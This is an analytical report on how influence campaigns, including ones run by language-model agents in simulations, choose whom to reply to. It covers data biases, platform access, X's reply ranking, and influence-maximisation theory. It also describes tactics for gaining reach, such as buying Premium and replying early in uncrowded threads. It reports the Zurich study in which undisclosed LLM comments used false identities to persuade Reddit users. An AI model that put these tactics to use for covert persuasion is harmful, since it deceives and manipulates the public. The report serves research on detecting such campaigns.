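Ordinary users reply to prominent people too, so a positive follower coefficient does not distinguish a campaign from them. The analyst should fit the same model to ordinary users who discussed the same subject in the same weeks. If their coefficient is 0.25 and the campaign's is 0.10, the campaign favored large accounts less than they did. Linvill and Warren's comparison of Russian trolls with ordinary users suggested that the trolls also favored large accounts less.

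*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a control group can change a study's conclusion. An earlier study had reported that the influence operations of thirteen states were deliberately interacting with one another. Pantè and colleagues scored each account by how much of its activity went to another state's accounts, adjusted for how many of those accounts' posts it could have answered. The total number of replies between the Egyptian-Emirati and Qatari operations looked suspicious, but organic users who discussed the same topics had similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). None of the new study's 197 tests, which also covered retweets and shared links, found significant coordination between states. The control users came from shared hashtags, which can capture a broader or narrower conversation than the campaign's,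 so the result depends partly on how well the two groups match.

Campaigns may also reply to prominent people because of their role. A campaign about a war will reply to the defence minister whatever the minister's follower count. The analyst can account for this by comparing people in the same role, such as reporters covering the war. If the campaign replied to reporters with 5,000 followers as readily as to those with 500,000, their jobs explain the choice better than their follower counts do.

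Keyword scripts can look strategic for a similar reason. A script that answers every post containing a politician's name will reach many journalists and other politicians, because they use the name often. But it will also answer people who use the name and have only a dozen followers, and ignore large accounts that discuss the politician without naming them. Once the model controls for whether a post contains the keyword, the follower coefficient should drop to about zero. Mustafaraj and Metaxas used the recipients' recent tweets to identify a script of this kind in the Coakley case.

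### Errors in the data

Counting only posts that got at least five replies from a campaign can favor famous accounts even if the campaign didn't target them. If the campaign's accounts reply at random to posts they see, an obscure post might get an average of 0.5 replies from the campaign, and a post with ten times the exposure an average of 5. If replies arrive independently, the obscure post has about one chance in 5,800 of getting five or more, while the prominent post has a 56% chance. The threshold therefore turns a tenfold difference in exposure into a more than 3,000-fold difference in the chance of being counted.

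The analyst can detect this by repeating the calculation with thresholds of one, two, three and ten replies. If the median follower count rises with the threshold, the threshold may be producing at least part of the result. The files that Pote and colleagues published don't allow this check because they leave out every target tweet below the five-reply threshold, according to Pote's *Datasheet for “Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations”*.

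Deleted and suspended accounts leave gaps in the list of targets. When more than half the targets are missing, as in that study, the surviving accounts can't bound the true median, because the missing ones could all have fewer followers than the smallest survivor or more than the largest. But the archive still contains the campaign's replies, so the analyst can compare missing and surviving targets by date, language and number of replies received. If the two groups differ in those ways, they probably differ in follower counts too.

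Unanswered posts also disappear, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. If small accounts' posts disappear more often, the remaining posts come from larger accounts, on average, than the full set the campaign could choose from. Its preference for large accounts then looks weaker than it was.

Follower counts are often recorded well after the replies were written. Pote collected ordinary users' replies and the comparison tweets in spring 2023, but people had written them over a period of years, and a profile fetched that late shows the account's following at the time of collection. The delay does little harm if all accounts grew at the same rate, but it exaggerates the preference for high-follower accounts if the targets grew faster, perhaps because the attack itself made them better known. An analyst who suspects this can check whether the follower coefficient is larger for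 older replies than for recent ones. Archived copies of profiles also help, but archives tend to hold more copies of famous people's pages, so they may work best for famous accounts, which need the correction least.

Finally, analysts study only the campaigns that someone has found. A minister or newspaper that receives 500 hostile replies can get a platform's attention, while 500 people who receive one each may never realise the same campaign targeted them. Platforms also decide what to disclose. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter's archive covered manipulation it could reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor, and that Reddit has published so few cases that outsiders cannot tell whether they are all it found. If campaigns discovered through victims' complaints targeted accounts with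 more followers than those found by automated detection did, the complaints have probably skewed the sample.

### What outsiders can obtain in 2026

Pote reports that Twitter's archive of state-backed operations was publicly available until summer 2024, and describes fetching the underlying tweets again from X as "prohibitively expensive". X has since replaced its monthly plans of $200 and $5,000 with a charge for each item, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (Czuryszkiewicz, 2026) lists the price as $0.005 per post. X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month and directs anyone who needs more to its Enterprise plan.

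A study of moderate size is affordable at that rate. Ten thousand replies, each with the post it answered and 24 posts the account left unanswered, would come to 260,000 posts and cost $1,300, plus the cost of looking up profiles. X's *How billing works* lists full-archive search among the services it bills this way. But researchers can't buy the feed that a suspended account saw, and the follower counts will be today's rather than those at the time of the replies.

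Researchers in the European Union may soon get X's data for free. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has since agreed to provide the data for free and to stop using contracts to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping it. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, which the EU's board of national regulators judged insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X promises only "appropriate volumes of data" and that nobody has defined the phrase.

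Meta's research tool, the Content Library, is poorly suited to questions about account size. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the posts Instagram showed a test account during the 2024 US election and then looked for them in the library. Meta included only accounts above a minimum number of followers, at first 25,000 and later 1,000, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. A study based on such data would miss small accounts, both those the campaign replied to and those it ignored. The library also uses its own identifiers, so a researcher cannot look up a suspicious comment thread directly by its URL. Researchers are limited to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts can use them all.

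TikTok's tool accepts the ID in a video's URL, but videos disappear from the tool quickly. Bekavac and Palmieri report that between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts in their sample became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political content. A researcher who starts collecting data after a campaign becomes news will have lost many of the posts the campaign could have replied to.

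Bluesky is probably the easiest platform to build an exposure baseline for. Its default feed is chronological, so an analyst who knows whom an account followed, and when, can rebuild most of what that feed contained. On the other platforms, only the company knows which posts it showed to which account. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* reports that in July 2025 the Commission adopted rules that open the internal data of very large platforms to researchers approved by a national regulator. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and a reply campaign during an election could plausibly qualify. If the platform had kept records of what it showed the campaign's accounts, researchers could measure the baseline instead of estimating it.

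## Whether high-follower accounts give a reply the most reach

An agent told to seek reach might reply to celebrities because their posts give replies the largest audience, or because follower counts are easy to find. To tell these reasons apart, an analyst has to work out which posts would have given the agent's replies the most reach.

People may see a reply under the post it answers, or they may see it because the target reshared it. Its expected audience, meaning the average over many similar replies, is

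expected audience = *V* × *s* + *q* × *A*

where *V* is the number of views the post gets after the reply appears, *s* is the share of those viewers who see the reply, *q* is the chance that the target reshares it, and *A* is the number of additional people a reshare would reach.

A reply can reach more people under a post with fewer views if it competes with fewer other replies. In a hypothetical example, a celebrity's post gets 1,000,000 views and 4,000 replies, and a local politician's gets 20,000 views and 20 replies. If a fifth of viewers open each thread and each of them reads ten replies at random, a reply to the celebrity is seen by 0.25% of the 200,000 people who open the thread, or 500 people. A reply to the politician is seen by 50% of the 4,000 people who open the thread, or 2,000 people.

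On these assumptions, a reply's audience in a thread with at least ten replies is twice the number of views per reply. The celebrity's post has 250 views per reply and the politician's has 1,000. If replies always rose in proportion to views, account size would not affect that audience.

Better placement reverses the order:

| Where the reply appears | Audience under the celebrity's post | Audience under the politician's post |
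| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the thread, at random | 500 | 2,000 |
| In the first ten for the first 5% of views, then out of sight | 10,000 | 200 |
| In the first ten throughout | 200,000 | 4,000 |

Replying to the celebrity's post can be the better choice even if the reply is unlikely to get a good place. A 1% chance of staying in the first ten, which is four times a random reply's chance, gives an expected audience of 2,000.

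Individual results would also vary widely around the average. If every reader saw the replies in the same order, one in every 400 replies to such posts would reach 200,000 people and the rest would reach nobody. An agent that sent 100 of these replies would have a 78% chance of reaching nobody, which could affect what it learned from its results.

Reshares can add to these audiences. If the politician reshares one reply in 200 and each reshare reaches 6,000 people, that adds 30 to the expected audience. A reshare by the celebrity reaches 300,000. If the celebrity reshared replies just as often, that would add 1,500, and the two posts would be almost level at 2,000 and 2,030. If the celebrity reshared one reply in 10,000, it would add only 30. The comparison depends heavily on *q*, and nobody seems to have measured how often prominent people reshare strangers' replies. A quarter of the recipients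 retweeted the message about Martha Coakley, but the operators had not picked them for their prominence.

The formula may also understate how much reach a celebrity's attention brings, because it counts only the audience of a single reshare. In a study of Twitter feeds in early 2023, Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that received attention from Elon Musk, the most central account in the network, tended to be more visible in algorithmic feeds. This is a correlation, and Musk may have noticed accounts whose posts were already spreading. But if his attention did raise their visibility, a reply that caught it could also have increased the reach of the replier's later posts.

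An agent that is good at seeking reach would therefore look for posts with many views and few replies, and would reply in crowded threads when its reply had a good chance of ranking near the top. In a choice model that already includes views and the number of replies, follower count should matter only because the account might reshare the reply. An agent that strongly preferred large accounts and ignored crowding would probably be using follower count as a proxy for reach. At least one reply tool, published on docs.rs, takes crowding into account by favouring posts with fewer replies.

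### How platforms place replies

X places replies from unverified strangers last unless the post's author has answered them. X also lists a Premium subscription among the things that can move a reply higher. A new campaign account usually has no followers and no answer from the author, so buying Premium is its most dependable way to avoid being placed last.

Paying X can change which post is the better target. Suppose a tenth of the replies under each of the two invented posts come from paying accounts, and X shows those first, in random order. Under the celebrity's post, there are 400 paid replies for ten places, so a paid reply has a 2.5% chance of getting a place and reaches 5,000 people on average, while an unpaid reply has no chance. Under the politician's post, a paid reply is sure of a place and reaches 4,000 people, while an unpaid reply has a 44% chance and reaches about 1,800 on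 average. The celebrity's post would therefore be slightly better for an account that pays, but far worse for one that doesn't.

X orders the replies within each group by how it predicts readers will react. It says the most useful information for this prediction is about the reply itself, such as its author and its likes. A reply that collects likes early can therefore rise and collect more, which gives early repliers an advantage that lasts beyond the first few minutes. Readers can partly override this order by sorting replies by date, which puts the newest on top, or by likes, which favours those that have had time to gather them. X also shows only some branches of a long conversation, and it considers fewer replies when its servers are busy.

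In July 2026 Nikita Bier announced that X would also make people's posts more visible to their mutual followers, because the algorithm had lacked information about mutual followers and people's friends had appeared less often in their replies, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Wherever friends' replies take the top places, fewer remain for strangers, including a campaign's accounts. This might matter more in ordinary users' threads, because a celebrity with two million followers may have few mutual followers.

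X also uses language models to judge replies. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras found that code published in May 2026 scores replies from 0 to 3 based on the surrounding conversation, but he couldn't see where X used the score. Later code does show an effect of AI scoring. In threads that involve large accounts, an extra AI score can demote a reply, according to *Demoted, but not labelled* (onyxdigital, 2026). Poor replies may therefore reach the smallest share of a post's viewers on the most-viewed posts.

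Most of what X has published concerns the For You feed, the app's default feed. This material helps explain how many views a post gets and how many people see a reshare, but not the order of replies in a thread. According to X (2026), the feed scores posts by weighting readers' predicted actions, much as the ranking of replies does. Follower count is not one of these actions, so a large following does not by itself guarantee a post many views.

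Outsiders disagreed about how much they could learn from the code. Early in 2026, researchers told Engadget that the January release did not offer useful transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). A much larger release in August added the weights and many of the filters, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has kept changing the weights since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release, lists five successive values for the weight on a predicted "not interested" response. The penalty grew by 29% between August and December 2026. An agent that relied on an older description of the ranking system could misjudge which posts were worth answering.

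*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that the 2023 version of Twitter's feed code gave 75 times as much weight to a predicted reply that the post's author would respond to as to a predicted retweet. This gave authors who wanted their posts to spread a reason to answer replies, even from strangers. The weights have since changed, but an author's answer still lifts a reply within a thread on X.

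Instagram first shows the comments it predicts a reader will find most relevant, and readers can switch to the newest comments or to those from paying Meta Verified users, according to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*. Replying to a larger account on Instagram should involve the same trade-off between more viewers and more competing replies, but Meta has not published the numbers needed to estimate it.

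An author on X can also limit replies to accounts the author follows, accounts the post mentions or verified accounts. For a campaign account outside the permitted group, *s* is zero no matter how many people view the post.

### Choosing many accounts at once

The formula ranks one post at a time, but a campaign replies to many posts whose audiences overlap. Somebody who follows ten political journalists may see the same message ten times but still counts as one person reached. Influence maximisation deals with this problem, and David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos gave it its standard form in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003).

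One of the models Kempe and his colleagues studied, the independent cascade, starts with a few accounts that share a message. Each account that shares it, including those that received it from a neighbour, gets one chance to pass it to each of its own neighbours and succeeds with a fixed probability. The process ends when nobody new shares. The task is to choose the *k* starting accounts that maximise the expected number of accounts that share the message. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten accounts from a thousand, which is too many to check, and they proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

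They could still guarantee a good answer because the spread has diminishing returns. Write *f*(*S*) for the expected spread from a set of accounts *S*. If *T* contains all of *S* and perhaps more, then for any account *v* outside *T*,

*f*(*S* with *v*) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* with *v*) − *f*(*T*)

An account *v* adds at least as much reach to a small set of accounts as to a larger set that includes the small one, because the larger set already reaches more of the people *v* would have reached.

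The greedy method uses this property. It picks the account with the largest spread, then repeatedly adds whichever account increases the spread most, until it has *k* accounts. The result always has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the spread of the best possible set. This is because, at each step, adding all *k* accounts of the best set would close the gap between the current spread and the best possible one. Diminishing returns imply that at least one of those accounts would close at least 1/*k* of the gap alone. The greedy method picks an account at least that good, which leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, which is always less than 37%. In practice, the spread has to be estimated by simulation, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

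Picking the accounts with the most followers doesn't guarantee the most reach, because their followers may overlap. Suppose journalist A has 100,000 followers, and journalist B has 90,000, of whom 80,000 also follow A. A gardening writer, C, has 40,000 followers and shares none with the journalists. A and B together reach 110,000 different people. A greedy method, which picks the account that adds the most new followers at each step, would choose A and C and reach 140,000. Political reporters probably share many followers, so targeting the most prominent ones wastes effort in the same way. C's readers may not care about politics, though, in which case the message should be less likely to spread through C.

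Kempe and his colleagues tested the methods on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In a model where people take up a message once enough of their neighbours have, the greedy method spread the message about 18% further than choosing the physicists with the most connections. An agent that knew only follower counts could therefore do quite well if every account it chose was certain to pass the message on.

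The mathematical problem assumes that the chosen accounts start by sharing the message, but a reply only asks for a reshare, and the target usually ignores it. An account with two million followers that reshares one reply in 100,000 is a worse target than one with 10,000 followers that reshares one in 100. Follower count is a poor guide if willingness to reshare falls quickly as accounts get larger. This seems likely, because prominent people receive so many replies and risk more by passing on something false.

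### Doubts about follower counts

Three older studies question whether a large following makes someone as good at spreading messages as one might expect. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter: The Million Follower Fallacy* (2010), Meeyoung Cha and her colleagues ranked Twitter users by how many followers, retweets and mentions they had. Only two people were in the top 20 on all three lists. The follower and retweet rankings had a correlation of about 0.55 across all the users compared, but only about 0.12 among the 10% with the most followers.

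Some of that drop is statistical, since correlations shrink when the people in a sample are already similar. But a campaign choosing among prominent accounts faces the same narrow range, where follower count is a weak predictor of which ones could get a message reshared. Cha and her colleagues therefore cast doubt on using followers to estimate *A* in the formula. Their data do not cover *q*, because they counted how often others retweeted these people, not how often these people retweeted strangers.

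In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds simulated networks in which each person adopts an opinion once a large enough fraction of their contacts have. In most of the conditions they tried, the most influential tenth of people started cascades only modestly larger than those started by ordinary people. Cascades grew large mainly when there were enough easily influenced people to carry them on. Influential people did matter much more in some conditions. The model also describes how people adopt opinions, so it may exaggerate the difficulty of spreading a link, which a person can share after seeing it once.

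Eytan Bakshy, Watts and two colleagues then studied real cascades in *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), tracing 74 million instances in which links spread from one of 1.6 million Twitter users. The users who started the largest cascades tended to have many followers and a record of past success. However, most users with those advantages did not start a large cascade on any given occasion, so it was hard to predict who would. They concluded that, under many plausible prices, a marketer would get the most spread for the money by paying people of average or below-average influence.

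That conclusion assumes that popular people charge more, so it doesn't directly apply to replies. An automated account can reply to a celebrity with no more effort than to anyone else, so ordinary users are better targets only if they are more likely to notice and reshare the reply. The finding about unpredictability does apply. An agent cannot rely on any single large account, so it would do better to spread its replies over many targets than to send hundreds to one.

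All three studies predate feeds that recommend posts from strangers, so the case against relying on follower counts is probably stronger for X or TikTok today than it was for Twitter in 2010.

### What simulations and experiments found

In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) simulated a social network to test whether bots do more damage when popular users follow them. People in the simulation either post something new or reshare something from their feed, and bots add worthless messages. When people followed fewer than about 1% of the bots, bots did slightly more harm if their followers were popular users rather than random ones. The difference almost disappeared when people posted more of their own material, which Lou and colleagues consider more realistic. Above 1%, bots did less harm with popular followers than with random ones.

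*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used a later version of the model, with a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers added about 500 fake accounts and compared several tactics. Each feed held the 15 most recent messages, and users were more likely to reshare messages that were appealing, recent and popular with their friends. For each tactic, the researchers measured the average quality of what real users saw and compared it with the average in the same network without fake accounts.

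Infiltration, meaning that real users follow the fake accounts, did the most harm. When each user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half of normal. Flooding gave the fake accounts' messages up to 32 times the exposure of other messages. When users had a 1% chance of following each fake account, flooding lowered quality to just under 70% of normal. Irresistibly appealing messages had about the same effect. With all three tactics at full strength, quality fell to 30% of normal.

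Truong and colleagues then gave the fake accounts the same number of followers as before but made popular users more likely to be among them. Average quality was significantly higher than with random followers, so targeting popular users did less harm. The popular users' feeds filled up with fake accounts' messages, which competed with one another for the 15 places, while most other users saw few of them. Influence maximisation predicts this kind of waste from overlapping audiences, but here full feeds also contributed.

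The result holds only at high infiltration. At the 10% level used in the targeting test, the average user followed about 50 fake accounts, compared with about 180 real ones. A reply campaign whose accounts have hardly any followers has far lower infiltration, closer to the conditions in which Lou and colleagues found that targeting popular users did slightly more harm or made no difference. Both models also concern who follows the fake accounts and leave out replies. They assume that popular users are at least as easy to win over as anyone else, which favours targeting them.

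Truong and colleagues also report that, for messages from fake accounts, the number of people exposed grew roughly as the number of reshares to the power 0.8, so ten times as many reshares brought only about 6.3 times as many viewers. An agent that added up the follower counts of everyone who might reshare its message would overestimate its reach.

For the 2015 conference paper *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues ran a field experiment on Twitter. They created 120 bot accounts and assigned each to one of three groups of 200 human users. The first group was chosen at random, the second had posted about web programming, and the third was made up of software developers who were closely connected to one another. Over 30 days, the bots followed people in their group and posted tweets, and they gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 people.

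The bots assigned to people with a shared interest gained the most followers, and those assigned to the tightly connected developers gained the fewest. A bot's activity level explained between 49% and 73% of the variation in followers within a group, more than its apparent gender or how it wrote its tweets. When comparing strategies, Freitas and colleagues left out the 38 bots that Twitter suspended. More active bots are also easier to detect, so the results for the remaining bots may exaggerate the benefit of activity.

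Freitas and colleagues did not compare targets by follower count, and their bots sent no replies. Their experiment does suggest that a shared subject matters, and topic fit is also important in models of target choice. An agent could reasonably reply to a small account that posts about the agent's subject instead of a large one that doesn't, because people there may be more willing to follow the agent or reshare what it writes.

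In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) measured how well coordinated accounts were placed in 4,116 retweet cascades from the 2019 UK general election. For each cascade, they counted the other users whom the coordinated accounts reached directly, then calculated the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from any positions in the cascade. In the larger cascades, the coordinated accounts often reached only about 10% of that maximum.

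That standard is harsh because the calculation uses the finished cascade, which nobody could have known in advance. The best position in a cascade is also often the original poster's, which an account retweeting a politician cannot take. The researchers identified these accounts by their similar behaviour, so some may have been ordinary activists.

State-backed campaigns did better in a second test. Di Marco and colleagues built networks of who had retweeted whom and simulated how far a message would spread from each campaign's accounts. For comparison, they started the message from the same number of accounts in the network's dense core, which they found by repeatedly removing the least connected accounts. Most of the Iranian campaigns and the campaign in Ecuador spread the message further than the core accounts did. Campaigns from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The number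 of accounts in a campaign did not explain the differences.

Accounts in a dense core tend to reach the same people, which may be why a more scattered campaign could reach more people. But the simulation counted the campaign's own accounts among those reached, so a campaign that mostly retweeted itself could appear well placed. Coordinated accounts made up 37% of the network for the United Arab Emirates. The study also looked at where a campaign's accounts sit in the network, not at whom they reply to, so it only indirectly supports the view that central accounts are not always the best targets.

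### Goals that favour other targets

An operator who wants an opinion to look common has reason to prefer the politician's post in the invented example. Forty replies would make up about 1% of the celebrity's thread but two-thirds of the politician's. Fewer people would see the replies there, but those who did would find a thread where most people seemed to share the opinion.

An agent trying to persuade one person at a time might ignore audiences. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this kind of persuasion between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules require posters to be available to answer within three hours, and a poster whose view has changed awards the responsible commenter a symbol called a delta. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language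 models, without telling anyone.

The experiment compared three kinds of comment. Some used only the text of the post. Others also used the author's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), about 9% to 18% of the comments won a delta, depending on the kind, compared with about 3% of comments by human users. Some of the accounts had claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor, and the forum's moderators complained to the university. The researchers then decided not to publish the study.

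People posting on this forum had asked for counterarguments and promised to read them, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention as they would under a celebrity's post. By the experiment's measure, a reply could fully succeed with almost no reach, because only its target had to read it. The success rates may not hold for people who have not asked anyone to change their minds. The researchers chose the forum, so the experiment does not show that a model would have looked for receptive people on its own.

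## Which accounts AI agents choose in simulations

Researchers can fill a simulated social network with language model agents, give some of them a campaign to run, and let them choose their own targets. Because the researchers can log every post each agent was shown and every reply it wrote, they don't have to estimate the exposure baseline.

Few studies have used this advantage. Most measure how far a message spreads or how many agents change their minds, and only one of the simulations discussed here provides much information about which accounts the campaign's agents replied to. In all of these simulations, the models worked from written instructions and were not trained to win engagement.

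### Ten campaign agents among forty users

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* simulated X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 stood in for organic users and had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 agreed with the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

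Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random sample of the rest. It could write a post, reshare, comment, like or follow.

The researchers compared three levels of coordination and ran each three times. At the lowest level, the campaign agents shared a goal but did not know who their teammates were. At the next, each agent had a list of its teammates. At the highest, the agents also held a planning session every five rounds. In each session, they received figures on how their recent posts had performed, each agent proposed three ideas, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies for the group.

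The strategies that agents proposed in these planning sessions suggest whom they would target. One recurring strategy was to boost content that was already doing well, and an agent advised the others to reshare and reply to posts, "particularly those with high engagement rates". Another was to look for receptive people by replying to outsiders who were already discussing related topics. Agents that had a list of teammates but no planning sessions gave similar reasons for resharing. One chose a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

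What the agents did was more inward-looking than the advice about outsiders suggests:

| Average over three runs | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Reshares by organic users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
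| Comments by organic users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the organic audience (0 to 1) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Agents directed 48% of their comments at teammates, about twice teammates' estimated share of the posts in their feeds. Teammates were nine of the 49 accounts an agent could answer, or 18%. Their share of the feed was somewhat higher, because half the feed came from followed accounts and about 27% of follow ties at the lowest level of coordination were between teammates. If everyone posted equally often, teammates would have written roughly 23% of the posts an agent saw.

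At that level the agents did not know who their teammates were, so they probably found one another through the content of their posts. Campaign agents' posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for organic users' posts. An agent looking for posts about its candidate would mostly have found its teammates' posts. Topic fit in the choice model could therefore explain much of the pattern.

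Campaign agents did not reach a broader audience by commenting on one another. The diversity score, which is higher when a campaign agent's interactions come evenly from many organic users, did not change significantly as coordination increased. Organic users reshared campaign posts 59% more often when the agents planned together than when they only shared a goal, but they commented no more often. The hashtag spread most easily among organic users who already agreed with the campaign. More than 80% of them adopted it after seeing no more than about ten campaign posts, while opponents needed to see many more.

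### Why engagement explains these choices better than followers

The study lists three things agents used when deciding how to act: feedback on their earlier posts, their memory of past activity and the posts in their feeds. The feedback included reshares and comments, and in planning sessions agents received these figures for the whole group. They then cited engagement to explain their choices. Other accounts' follower counts do not appear among the information agents used or the reasons they gave.

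Choosing posts by engagement can also explain why so many replies went to other campaign agents. Between 82% and 96% of the agents' reshares were of one another's posts, which raised engagement on those posts. An agent following advice to reply to popular posts would therefore often have replied to a teammate.

This is evidence that the agents chose posts by engagement, but it is weaker evidence that they would ignore follower counts if they could see them, because in this study they could not. The study also does not compare the engagement of posts the agents answered with that of posts they passed over, so the evidence for engagement is limited to what agents said in selected excerpts.

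Agents do not always carry out their plans. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), agents planned a persuasive message and then wrote it. Only 72.7% of the persuasion techniques in the plans also appeared in the messages. An agent that recommends replying to popular posts may likewise reply to other posts instead.

The simulation's small size limits what it can show about high-follower accounts. With 50 agents, no agent could have more than 49 followers, so the network had no equivalent of a celebrity or a national newspaper. The network was also dense, with between 74% and 89% of the possible comment or reshare links between campaign agents present, which left little room for differences between the levels of coordination.

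A random draw determined which type of action an agent took, and the model supplied the content, so the results do not show whether an agent that wanted attention would choose to reply rather than post. The researchers also used only one model and one hashtag, and three runs per level are too few to detect small differences.

### A larger campaign with more freedom to choose

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns on a much larger scale. Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, all running on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. One further run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents.

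A campaign in IO Factory goes through ten phases. The agents first study the population, its network and how susceptible people are, without posting. They then design their messages, set up accounts and publish their first material. In a later phase they can join conversations that civilians are likely to see, and after that they can reply and share repeatedly. A manager agent never posts but sends the others private guidance based on the campaign's progress and a summary of current opportunities.

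On its turn, a campaign agent sees a limited selection of content, such as recent posts from accounts it follows, search results or trending topics. It proposes one action that the current phase allows, and the software checks the proposal against the rules and carries it out. An agent can therefore pick its own targets, and the early study of the network could lead it to well-connected accounts.

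Olejnik and colleagues do not report whether the agents' choice of accounts affected the campaign's reach. In both of their main designs, 49.4% of civilians had an interaction involving a campaign agent. One design promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. The similar reach of two such different campaigns suggests that the network and the feed rules influenced reach more than the agents' choices did.

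They also measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 and compared them with those in matched runs without a campaign. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 points, and trust in public institutions fell by about 0.34. These shifts depend on a language model's judgement of each post and on a formula for how much a post changes someone's mind, so they are not estimates of what would happen to real people. Neither the shifts nor the reach figures show whether popular accounts were useful targets.

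An analyst could probably answer the question from the same runs, because the software keeps linked records of actions, visible posts and exposures. These records would allow a comparison between the accounts that campaign agents replied to and those whose posts they saw but did not reply to. The answer might hold for only one model, though. The system also worked with the Qwen and GLM models in preliminary runs, but Olejnik and colleagues warn that the stories the agents invent and the posts they write may differ between models.

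### Popular positions that researchers assigned

*Belief Cascades* tests what happens when a persuader already has a popular account. The researchers used the follow links of five small Twitter networks, with 18 to 42 accounts each, and had a language model run every account. They always gave one persuader the most-followed account. In half the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite side from a relatively distant position. The 4,400 runs, each ten rounds long, covered 55 policy statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

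Because the researchers assigned the positions, the study cannot show whether a persuader would have looked for a popular account. When two persuaders competed, the average agent saw about 50 posts directly from each side, so having the most followers seems to have brought little extra exposure in such small networks.

In all four models, each post from the second persuader was also associated with a larger change of opinion than each post from the first. For GPT-4o, the change per post was 0.0069 for the second persuader and 0.0055 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the second persuader always argued against the statement, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The models may have found objections more convincing.

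When a lone persuader held the most-followed account in the densest network, only 22% to 52% of the other agents moved noticeably towards its position, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser networks. However, the researchers had set each agent's initial opinion by how close it was to the persuader. In the dense network nearly everyone was close and began by agreeing, so opinions had less room to rise. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence against targeting well-connected communities.

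Persuaders also replied more when they had an opponent, with comments making up 49% to 60% of their actions. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* does not report how popular the recipients were, but the result suggests that a campaign's agents might reply more when someone contradicts them.

The choice of model affected how much the other agents replied. In the runs with one persuader, comments made up 43% to 49% of GPT-4o agents' actions, while GPT-4.1 agents mostly liked posts. An evaluator who tested only GPT-4.1 might conclude that agents rarely reply.

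### How the wording of a profile changes the target

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such results depend on details researchers tend to regard as harmless. The study simulated 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. The agents had fixed opinions and no campaign to run. Their network contained a few hubs, or accounts with far more connections than the rest.

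Each agent received up to five recent posts from its neighbours in the network, then chose to post, repost, reply or stay silent. To repost or reply, it picked one of these posts. It also received its own follower count, but the feed showed only each post's author ID, action type and text. Agents therefore could not use other accounts' follower counts or any likes to choose a target.

Hubs could still receive more replies than other accounts, even when no agent recognised them as hubs, because their posts appeared in more feeds. They also influenced who talked to whom. When Ye and colleagues moved the hub positions between supporters and opponents of regulation, without changing the number of connections in the network, the amount of interaction between like-minded agents changed.

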